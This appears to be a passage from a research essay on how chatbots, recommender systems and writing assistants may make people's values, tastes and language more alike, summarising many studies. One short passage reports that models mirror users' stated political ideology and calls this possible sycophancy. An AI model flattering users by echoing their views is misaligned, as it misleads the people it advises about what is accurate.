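Six chatbots also shared a bias toward the status quo in climate-related advice. For *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), Wynes, Shah and Milardović wrote 24 policy dilemmas, each in two versions, one where the policy was new and one where it already existed. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would slightly reduce emissions savings. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), one chatbot advised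 against introducing the pause but advised keeping it when it was already in place. Across 28,800 answers, the chatbots advised going ahead with existing plans about 70% of the time and with new ones 34% of the time. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation. The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating.

The models share this bias, but it doesn't push everyone towards the same policies. If one country pauses its turbines and its neighbour does not, chatbots with this bias would defend both arrangements. They would help preserve differences between the two countries but discourage each from trying the new things that Mill's experiments of living require.

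People also favour the status quo, and the reported figures do not show whether chatbots do so more strongly. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that, in a separate experiment on moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger bias towards doing nothing than people had.

### Why the answers are narrow

The narrowing begins with the training text. According to research reviewed in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026), some groups have written much less of this text than others or appear in it mainly through other people's descriptions. Even a model that reproduced the text perfectly would give a skewed picture of what people think.

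Models also tend to exaggerate whatever is most common in their training text, which researchers call *mode collapse*. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, for love stories about a nurse. By default, it made the nurse a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when Rios-Sialer started the story with a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes changed the plot to make the nurse a woman.

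Training on human approval can narrow the answers further. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a secular message of condolence and 40% prefer a religious one, and that the model at first writes each kind half the time. The reward model puts the gap between the two at ln(60/40), or about 0.41. In the standard formula, training then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by *e* raised to the power 0.41/β, where β measures how strongly the developers hold the model to its starting point. (This β is not the measure of people's reliability used for distortion.)

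If β is 1, the trained model writes the secular message 60% of the time, which matches the labellers. If β is 0.1, a common setting, it does so 98% of the time. Real training may stop before it gets that far, but the studies Rios-Sialer reviews found that models were less varied after this stage than before it.

Reward models may also favour one answer where people have no clear favourite. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely when people disagreed about an answer or when answers were about equally good. Training on such scores can push a model towards one of several answers that people like equally well.

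Labellers usually see only answers that a model has written, so if those answers are narrow, the labellers' choices cannot correct them. Zhang and colleagues found that in 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four model answers contained none that expressed traditional values or none that expressed survival values. A devout labeller who is offered four secular answers cannot show that she would prefer a religious one. Drawing the answers from 21 different models did not solve the problem, and the team still had difficulty teaching models the missing values with the standard training methods it tried.

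None of this fully explains why different companies' models are so similar. Many companies train on much the same public web text and use similar methods, so similar results would not be surprising. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may also share data sources, or that some models may have learned from text that other models wrote. They could not test these explanations because the companies keep their training details private.

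### Evidence for more than one pole

The values a model expresses vary with the language of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that the models leaned less towards secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English. In Hindi, some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. A Hindi speaker and an English speaker who use the same model may therefore get advice that rests on different values. Most studies would miss this because they test models only in English.

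Models from different countries also give different answers, at least about politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked a range of models to describe prominent and controversial people from recent history. Western and non-Western models gave different assessments of people involved in international conflicts, and the same model's assessments differed between Chinese and English. Some of these differences are deliberate, because Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023.

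The differences seem to be smaller on everyday and less politically sensitive questions. A Chinese and an American chatbot may disagree about Taiwan but give the woman similar advice about her father. DeepSeek's model put relationships last in the Reddit dilemmas, as the two American models did. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) compared the environmental attitudes of 31 models and found no systematic link between those attitudes and where the models came from.

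Developers can also give a model a different outlook on purpose. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado spent less than $300 to train an OpenAI model further on conservative answers, and called the result RightWingGPT. So a company, party or government that didn't want the values most models express by default could train a model to express others fairly cheaply.

If many people chose chatbots that matched their politics or their country, the models could make people within each camp more alike without bringing the camps closer together, and might even push them further apart. That would do little to make a single alignment target easier to set. For now, there is stronger evidence that the best-known models are similar on everyday questions than that people want alternatives.

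### What survives when users give context

The figures for narrowness mostly describe how models answer when they know nothing about the person asking. Even a slight change to the request can make one idea less dominant. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as asking for something original that avoided clichés. With the most effective rewordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

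Asking models directly for different values works better. Zhang and colleagues told models to write four responses "that represent diverse values", without saying which ones. With this instruction, 60% of the sets included at least one traditional answer, up from 15%, and 53% included at least one answer that expressed survival values, up from 30%. One model with the instruction produced more useful training material than 21 models without it. The models had evidently learned about these values but seldom expressed them unless asked for diverse values.

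Telling a model where someone lives also moves its answers toward that country's, but only partway. Dang and colleagues first told their three models only that they were a person living in Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam, then added a profile based on how people in that country had answered the World Values Survey. The fuller profile brought the models closer to the real country, especially for India and Vietnam, although prompts alone had limited effect. When the researchers pushed a model along one axis of the map, it also moved along the other, as if a more religious person had to care more about security as well. The two are correlated among real people too, but a model that always links them would serve the many exceptions badly.

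The same limits appear in other kinds of advice. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they lived in Norway, where such cars are very popular, than to users in Canada. In both countries, the chatbots recommended electric cars at a lower rate than people were already buying them. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025), researchers gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 survey respondents and asked for their likely views. The predicted opinions were less varied than the real ones. Even a model given someone's age, race and education tends to predict the views of a typical member of that person's group.

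Users can tell a model what they think as well as who they are. The models in *Greener Than Humans?* tended to mirror a user's stated political ideology. This mirroring is good for diversity, though it may be sycophancy more than understanding.

A user who tells a chatbot that duty comes first in her family will probably get different advice from someone who only asks whether to quit a job. Any influence towards the values that models share should therefore be strongest on people who say little about themselves and accept the first answer.

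## What recommender systems have done to tastes and opinions

Most people have used chatbots for only a few years, so the chatbots' shared leanings have had little time to change anyone's values. Recommender systems have been choosing what people see for much longer, and researchers have measured their effects on what people buy, listen to and think.

A recommender can make its users more alike through *popularity feedback*. It shows popular items to more people, more people choose them, and they become more popular still. Suppose two equally good songs come out on the same day and one, by chance, gets a few more plays in the first hour. If the app lists the leading song first, and 70% of listeners play whatever is listed first, that song will end up with about 70% of the plays. *Cultural Divergence in popular music* (Bello and Garcia, 2021) describes a 2006 experiment in which Salganik and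 colleagues let some listeners see what others liked. Popularity was more unequal among those listeners than among people who chose independently.

Personalization can divide users instead. If younger and older listeners like different songs and the app shows each group its own favourites, popularity feedback runs separately within each group. The table shows four hypothetical listeners who each play two of the four songs A, B, C and D.

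| | Young listener 1 | Young listener 2 | Older listener 1 | Older listener 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | A, C | B, D | A, D | B, C |
| One chart for everyone | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| One chart for each age group | A, B | A, B | C, D | C, D |

Without a recommender, listeners of the same age have no songs in common, and every young listener shares one song with each older listener. With a chart for each age group, listeners of the same age play exactly the same songs, and young listeners share none with older ones. Every song still has two listeners, so the change would not show up in sales figures.

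Values could follow the same pattern. Suppose two equal groups are centred on +0.5 and −0.5 on the scale from personal ambition to family duty, with a variance of 0.75 within each. The variance of the whole population is the variance within the groups plus the squared distance of each group's centre from the middle, or 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. If feeds pull the groups out to +0.9 and −0.9 and cut the variance within each to 0.19, the total is still 0.19 + 0.81 = 1. A single policy for everybody would serve people no better than before, but with one policy for each group, the average loss would fall from 0.75 to 0.19. This division would make alignment easier for a company that served each group separately, but not for one that had to serve both with the same system.

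### Choices that narrow while tastes stay the same

Much of the early research dealt with online shops. Some people expected recommenders to help customers find obscure products, and others expected them to make bestsellers sell even better. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar used a mathematical model and simulations to show how both could be right. A recommender can show each customer products that are new to her, but it often shows similar customers the same ones.

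*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of four users who each consume a different one of four items, A, B, C and D, until a recommender leads all of them to consume A and B. Each user's range has doubled, but the four have become identical and nobody chooses C or D any more. The paper also cites a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, which found that recommendations left each person's range unchanged or slightly wider but reduced variety across users as a whole.

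A recommender that keeps learning has a further problem, because it learns from choices that its earlier recommendations influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived at every step, and each user picked one item based on how much she expected to like it and how high it was in her list. She would pick the tenth item over the first only if she expected to like it more than six times as much.

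The researchers compared four ordinary kinds of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that had perfect information about what every user would enjoy. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two users with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or one third.

Recommenders trained only once briefly made users a little more alike than the ideal recommender did, and then the difference faded. When retrained at every step, all four ordinary kinds of recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the difference kept growing without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed what they chose. The recommender that showed everybody the most popular items had the strongest effect across the whole population. Users who got less enjoyment also tended to be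 those who had become most like their nearest neighbour, so people with unusual tastes probably bore much of the harm from the narrowing.

Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed, so this result shows that people's choices can converge even when their preferences do not. It does not show whether recommenders change people's tastes. A company that inferred its users' preferences from their clicks would overestimate how much they agreed, and an alignment target built on those clicks would be too narrow. Unlike capture, this is a measurement error, which a company can try to correct. In preliminary tests, Chaney and colleagues adjusted the weight of each choice to allow for the recommender's influence, which made users' choices less alike and increased their enjoyment.

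### What happened to listening

The simulation and the early shop research are now mainly of historical interest, since recommenders have become much more personalized. In April and May 2019, Holtz and colleagues tested the effects of personalization on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten suggested podcasts. One group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same sex, age group and country. The other group saw podcasts a neural network picked based on the music they played.

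Holtz and colleagues found that personalized suggestions increased podcast plays by 29%. The suggestions also lowered the average variety of an individual's choices by 11.5% and raised diversity across users by 6%. Lee and Hosanagar found the opposite pattern. Holtz and colleagues measured individual variety by *entropy*, which is zero if all of a listener's plays fall into one category, such as comedy or true crime, and rises as the listener spreads them more evenly over more categories.

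The fall in individual variety is less certain than the rise in plays. Holtz and colleagues could calculate variety only for people who played at least one podcast. Personalization led some people to play podcasts who would otherwise have played none, and these newcomers may have had narrower interests. The experiment also compared two kinds of recommendation, so it does not show what would have happened without recommendations. Because the suggestions stayed the same throughout the two weeks, the feedback loop that Chaney and colleagues simulated could not develop.

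Listening also diverged between countries. Bello and Garcia compared Spotify's daily top 200 songs in 39 countries from January 2017 to June 2020. The charts came to include a wider variety of songs, artists and record labels, and different countries' charts had less in common. The change began at the top of the charts. Countries also fell into clusters, with Spain closer to Latin America than to the rest of Europe, and these clusters seemed, if anything, to become more distinct. *Local Trends in Global Music Streaming* (Way, Garcia-Gathright and Cramer, 2020) analysed all of Spotify's streaming data over five and a half years and found that listeners' preference for local music rose from 2014 to 2019.

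Recommendations may not have caused this divergence. Bello and Garcia cite an estimate that recommendations account for at most a fifth of Spotify's streams. The charts began to diverge two years before Spotify announced a more personalized system in March 2019, and they also diverged on iTunes. People who joined Spotify later liked local music more than early users did, so part of the trend may reflect a change in who was using Spotify. *The Sound of Diversity*, from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, suggests that algorithms and playlists could favour global stars, while investment in local musicians and supportive policies help countries resist this.

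*Does digitization lead to the homogenization of cultural content?* compared how hit songs sounded, using weekly charts from ten countries between 1990 and 2015. Hits grew more alike acoustically when iTunes and then YouTube were new ways to get music, and more varied once streaming services such as Spotify arrived. So hits did not steadily become more alike as software took over much of the choosing. None of this shows what happened to values, since people can go back to listening to their own country's singers without changing their views on divorce.

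### Experiments on political feeds

The best evidence about opinions comes from experiments that altered what consenting users saw. During the 2020 US election, academics and researchers at Meta ran several on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023) replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw more posts from moderate friends. Their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly.

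*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether feeds entrench people's views by surrounding them with people who agree. The median American user got about half of what she saw from sources that shared her politics and 15% from sources on the other side. For some of the 23,377 participants, the researchers cut the like-minded share from about 54% to 36% for three months. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile.

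One might not expect this change to have a large effect, because posts from sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap and politics made up only about 7% of what the median user saw. But another experiment in the series, which reduced reshared posts, also left opinions unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some participants could choose from two recommendations on each side of the issue. For others, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched.

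The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their attitudes. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. On an attitude scale from 0 to 1, the few significant shifts were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and participants answered the final questions immediately afterwards, so the experiments cannot show what years of viewing would do.

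The videos themselves could persuade viewers. Moderates' views depended more on whether their first video was liberal or conservative than on the mix of recommendations that followed. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's real recommendations did not become steadily more extreme. After an extreme video, they were slightly more moderate on average. This counts against the simplest version of Russell's claim that feeds push users towards extremes to make them predictable. However, YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, before the researchers collected their data.

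### Why switching a feed off may not undo its effects

Taking an algorithmic feed away from long-standing users may be a poor test of how it affected them when they first joined. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the algorithm on and off with 4,965 American users of X in the summer of 2023. At the start, about a quarter used a chronological feed and the rest used the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks.

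| View at the end | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Stayed on algorithmic feed | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |

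Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, on a measure that combined all the questions on those topics. Switching it off had no significant effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

The accounts people followed help explain the difference. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts and far fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. People who left it kept following the accounts they had already found, so their chronological feeds still contained much of what the algorithm had introduced them to. This explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen a chronological feed before the study may differ from other users in ways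 the researchers could not measure.

If the explanation is right, the Facebook and Instagram results do not rule out that those feeds had already influenced people. Most participants had probably used the algorithm long before the experiment, and three months without it may not have reversed its effects. Gauthier and colleagues point out that political polarization fell among people in a 2018 study who stopped using Facebook altogether, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed.

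The shift on X was in one direction, but it did not clearly make users more alike. Most of the shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably, but if the pattern is real, the algorithm moved the average user to the right and left Democrats further from everybody else. Gauthier and colleagues add that such effects depend on the platform owner's preferences, so another owner's feed might push people the other way.

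Feeds can also change how warmly political opponents feel towards each other. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) asked 1,256 American users of X to install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

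Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended about 2.1 degrees warmer than a comparison group, and those who saw more ended about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans' feelings towards the other party had taken about three years to change by that much. But the estimates are imprecise, and the range for the first is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey also came only a day after the experiment ended. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in that survey.

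Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a feed that reduces division, and about three quarters of its participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. A platform could therefore make political opponents like each other a little more without their knowing why. Many people would welcome that result, but it would not meet Mill's condition that agreement should come from freely comparing opposite opinions, because nobody would have persuaded the users of anything.

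### From feeds to values, and from feeds to assistants

In these experiments, the slant of a feed changed what people watched within minutes, and switching on an algorithm changed people's views of current events within weeks. Party loyalty did not change. A summary of the 2026 study by the University of St.Gallen, where one of the study's researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift. The kind of values that the World Values Survey measures may shift even more slowly, but none of these experiments set out to measure them.

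Experiments of this length would miss slow change. If feeds moved people's values by 0.01 standard deviations a month, a three-month study would have to detect a shift of 0.03 standard deviations, a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. Over ten years, the same drift would total 1.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to nearly the 90th percentile. There is no evidence of such a drift, but existing studies cannot rule it out.

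The record is also an uncertain guide to assistants that write and advise. A feed chooses among posts, songs and videos that mostly come from many people, so even a narrow feed draws on a varied supply. An assistant writes its own answers, and Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models often write similar ones. Feeds also learn from each user's history, which tends to separate people with different tastes. A chatbot that knows little about its users gives them more similar answers, so it is more like the single chart that everyone sees.

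Assistants may also be more persuasive than feeds. People mostly come across politics in a feed while looking for something else, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for advice wants an answer and can raise objections. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a single conversation changed minds far more than any of these feeds did, although the AI was told to persuade and had a factual claim to argue against.

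Other differences make feeds the stronger influence. Participants in the X experiment by Piccardi and colleagues had their feeds open for an average of 44 minutes a day, and few people spend that long asking a chatbot about right and wrong. A feed can also introduce people to activists they then follow for years, while a chatbot's advice may end with the conversation. Models trained on text that earlier models helped write could create their own feedback loop, but it would work through language as well as choices.

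A feed might show the woman deciding whether to go home to her father dozens of posts by daughters who went home and daughters who didn't, and the algorithm would set how many of each she saw. A chatbot would give her one reply, and might then draft the letter telling her brother her decision.

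## What writing assistants do to language and cultural expression

If a chatbot drafts the woman's letter to her brother, the letter may state her decision accurately but in words she would never have chosen. Some of what is lost is only habit, such as the length of her sentences. But people's words also reflect their judgments about what is worth mentioning, and an assistant that supplies the words may end up supplying some of those judgments too.

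### What polishing removes

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) examined more than 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts posted since 2018. The researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing and calculated the variance of the scores for each month.

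After ChatGPT's release, the variance declined in all three collections. In the abstracts, it had already been falling, but it then fell nearly three times as fast. For the stories and abstracts, but not the news articles, the share of texts that detection software attributed to AI helped predict later changes in variance. This is weak evidence about causes. The test on Reddit stories allowed for delays of up to 20 months but used less than seven years of data.

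An experiment gives firmer evidence. Researchers had three language models polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. They report that this cut the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50% but hardly changed the meaning. That corresponds to a smaller drop, of 11% to 29%, in the typical distance from the average.

The effect also depended on the model and the instruction. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, their variance rose by 23%. The other two models were GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, and all three are now several generations old.

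Sourati and colleagues then tested whether polishing hides a writer's traits. They trained software to guess the personality, politics or moral values of people whose traits they knew from other sources. On a scale from 0 to 1, the software scored 0.640 for moral values on the original texts and 0.578 on the polished ones, while random guessing would have scored 0.521. Polishing therefore removed about half of the software's advantage over chance. The software also mistook Republicans for Democrats more often than the reverse.

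However, the software had learned from unpolished writing, so software trained on polished texts might find clues that this test missed. Some of the clues that the researchers describe as lost were already weak before polishing. For example, people who cared more about loyalty used slightly more words about friends, and polishing reduced that correlation from 0.075 to 0.060, which was no longer statistically significant. The much stronger correlation between caring about purity and using religious words stayed at about 0.21.

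In their separate opinion article, Sourati and colleagues accept that losing such clues can protect people from surveillance and from prejudice against their dialect. But a standard style can also hide from doctors possible early signs of Alzheimer's disease, such as repetition and missing small words.

### How a suggested phrase becomes content

Polishing starts from a finished text, but autocomplete makes suggestions while the writer is still deciding what to say. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Fifty-three participants wrote without AI, and the other 65 saw suggestions of up to ten words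 from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

Two of the Diwali texts show how a suggested phrase can affect what a writer describes. A participant who wrote alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another participant used the assistant, whose first suggestion for a favourite festival was always Christmas. When this participant typed "Di", the assistant completed the name and added "because of". That phrase needs a noun after it, and the participant wrote "the lights and sweets". The text also mentions gifts, new clothes and "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". These details are accurate for Diwali, but most would also fit a description of Christmas.

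If the first participant had used the assistant too, it might have offered to complete "On this occasion, I" with something about celebrating with "family and friends", one of its most frequent phrases in this task. That would have been true, so the participant might well have accepted it, leaving out the verb "worship" and the goddess. The participant's beliefs would be the same, but a reader would learn only that the family gets together at Diwali, not that they pray.

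The two real texts are by different people, and the second writer may simply be less religious. The assisted text also keeps some local detail, such as painting the house to welcome prosperity. To look for a general pattern, Agarwal and colleagues used software to score how similar the Indian and American texts on each topic were. The average score rose from 0.48 without the assistant to 0.54 with it.

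The Indian participants' assisted texts came closer to what Americans wrote alone by 0.22 standard deviations, while the Americans' assisted texts moved towards unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. Software trained to guess the writer's country was right 91% of the time for unassisted texts and 84% for assisted ones. Its accuracy fell from 83% to 60% for the emails, which mentioned no festivals or favourite foods, so the assistant had affected more than the choice of topic. Grammar correction was similar in both countries, so it did not seem to explain the change.

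The evidence that people changed their topics is weaker. No Indian participant who wrote alone chose sushi as a favourite food, but three of the 36 with the assistant did. The share who wrote about an Indian public figure was 54% without the assistant and 44% with it. These differences could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The similarity results are also less certain than they look, because the statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent when they came from only 118 people.

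Indian participants also relied on the assistant more, which may partly explain why their writing shifted more. It supplied about 53% of their text, compared with 42% of the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this greater reliance is a cultural difference designers should take into account, not a flaw in the experiment. In a preliminary check, they found that the model made Indian suggestions once the text contained Indian context. The bias was strongest at the start of a text, when the assistant had the least information about the writer.

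### Better stories that resemble one another

In an influential early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, some for up to five, and the rest got no help. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

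Writers who could get five ideas from an AI produced stories that readers rated 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful, a measure that included how publishable they seemed. Almost all the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a test of creativity, whose stories became about as good as those of the most creative writers. This narrowing of the gap in quality is also a form of homogenization, but few people would object to it.

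The stories also became more similar. On a 0-to-100 scale, their similarity to the average story in their group rose by 0.9 points when writers were offered one AI idea and 0.7 when they were offered up to five, roughly a tenth of the range among unassisted stories. Offering more ideas made the stories better but did little to make them more varied. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

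Most later studies have had similar results. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI, and found that AI use reduced the diversity of meanings by a small but statistically significant amount. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, there is about a 59% chance that an assisted work is more like its neighbours than an unassisted work is, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

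The effect was stronger when the task limited which ideas were suitable than when almost any idea would do. Some evidence also suggests that it can persist after people stop using AI. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes the researchers comparing it to *fixation*, a well-known effect in which seeing an example narrows a person's later ideas. A popular chatbot could cause fixation in millions of people at about the same time, far more than a teacher could by showing one model essay to a class of thirty.

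### Newspapers and conversation

If assistants are changing language on a large scale, the words they overuse should turn up in texts written outside experiments. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for them in online news. To identify these words, Juzek gave a version of GPT-4.1 the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the journalists'. In English, the verb "emphasize" appeared in the opening words of 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'.

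Juzek then took the 20 words that the model overused most in each language and counted them in real news. On average, their use rose by 15.1% between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while use of comparison words fell by 4.5%. Use of the model's words rose in 26 languages, by as much as 89% in Romanian, and fell in eight, including by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese. The mix of news sites in the data changed from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for that.

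Many of the overused words have similar meanings across languages. The model overused verbs for emphasizing or highlighting in 24 of the 34 languages, perhaps because preferences it learned mainly in English carried over to the others. But Juzek cautions that this does not mean the languages are already becoming more similar overall. Different companies' models also favour different words. In English, GPT's preferences had a correlation of 0.85 with those of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only 0.46 with those of Google's Gemini.

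Writers' vocabulary can change without much change in how they organise their work. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, studied 1.8 million engineering articles. Use of words associated with language models rose to 82% above its earlier trend in the abstracts, while the articles' organisation stayed close to trend. The study does not establish that AI caused the change.

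Journalists and engineers may be pasting in a model's words without adopting them. Unscripted speech is a better test of whether people have adopted these words, because speakers have to produce them themselves. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed about 737,000 hours of podcasts, using software to select spontaneous talk. They estimated how often people would have said a word without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed the same path before its release.

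Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve", a word typical of early ChatGPT, 44% more often than this estimate. Sports podcasts showed no such rise. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common on the science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

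People pick up words from one another in much the same way, but no human talks to hundreds of millions of people. The experiment shows that a brief exchange is enough to pass on a word, but it doesn't show that the habit lasts more than a few minutes.

The influence may also reach people who never use a chatbot. Sourati told the University of Southern California's Dornsife college that if many people around him spoke and thought a certain way, he would feel pressure to do the same because it would seem more credible.

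### Smaller languages

A language can lose speakers, or its speakers can lose what is distinctive about how they express themselves. Linguists count about 7,000 living languages and consider more than 40% of them endangered. Most of the endangered languages were in decline long before chatbots existed, often because parents stopped passing them on to children who would need a larger language at school and work. AI could add to the pressure if, for example, a teenager in Kyrgyzstan chooses to write in Russian because a chatbot is more fluent in it than in Kyrgyz. None of the studies of AI-assisted writing described here measured whether people switch languages in this way.

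Juzek's results on distinctive expression provide little evidence about the most vulnerable languages. The study included only languages with software that could analyse their grammar and several years of online news, which rules out most endangered languages. Kyrgyz qualified, but it had one of the smallest collections of text, so its result is among the least reliable. Juzek suggests that any homogenizing effect would probably be strongest in languages with little computer-readable text, but presents this as a possibility, not a finding.

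Models can also bring foreign content into languages that are not endangered. According to USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, a review led by the psychologist Yalda Daryani found that models often give American or European examples, such as US holidays, even when users write in other languages. The models' descriptions of non-Western traditions tend to be less detailed or more stereotyped.

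Improving the models could reduce one kind of loss and increase the other. A chatbot that wrote excellent Kyrgyz would give the teenager less reason to switch to Russian. But more people would then write Kyrgyz with its help, and their Kyrgyz might take on the phrases the chatbot uses most often.

### Words that fade and writers who resist

Not all of these changes have lasted. By the end of the podcast data, science and technology speakers were using "delve" 15% less often than Yakura and colleagues estimated they would have without ChatGPT, although "meticulous", "boast" and "showcase" were still more common than estimated. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, found that "delve" also spiked there in 2024 and had declined by 2026.

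The CHI study attributes the decline to newer models, which use the word less. It argues that if authors had been avoiding words that sounded like AI, all of the well-known examples would have become less common, but only some did. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) favours the avoidance explanation. It found that people's writing moved towards the style of language models in early 2023 and partly back from late 2023, and it attributes the reversal to a growing stigma against text that sounds like AI.

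The podcasts suggest that the decline of "delve" was partly due to people avoiding it. If the only cause had been newer models using the word less, its use should have returned to normal, but it fell below normal. Speakers had likely learned that the word could make them sound as if they relied on AI.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports that many readers who learned AI had helped write a text complained that it lacked sincerity or sounded mechanical. One reader of a letter of encouragement said they had just wanted a few words in the sender's own voice.

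*AI与人* (Liu Xia 刘霞, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, summarises a *Nature* news feature of 1 September 2026 that presented several views of where this could lead. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the experiment in India and the United States, thinks AI can produce junk but can also help people express themselves. De Rooij thinks it can lead people away from their habitual ideas as well as towards obvious ones. The anthropologist Alberto Acerbi points out that new cultures keep emerging on a small scale even as the number of languages falls. The article adds that people want to be distinctive, especially when they fear that others will mistake their writing for a machine's.

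But avoiding a few notorious words may not bring back much variety. Writers can avoid only what they notice, and most people would not notice a change in the average complexity of their sentences. In the papers covered by the CHI study, the shift toward denser word choice and wider vocabulary did not reverse when "delve" declined. And if everyone drops the same words at the same time, their writing also becomes more alike.

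### What these texts reveal about values

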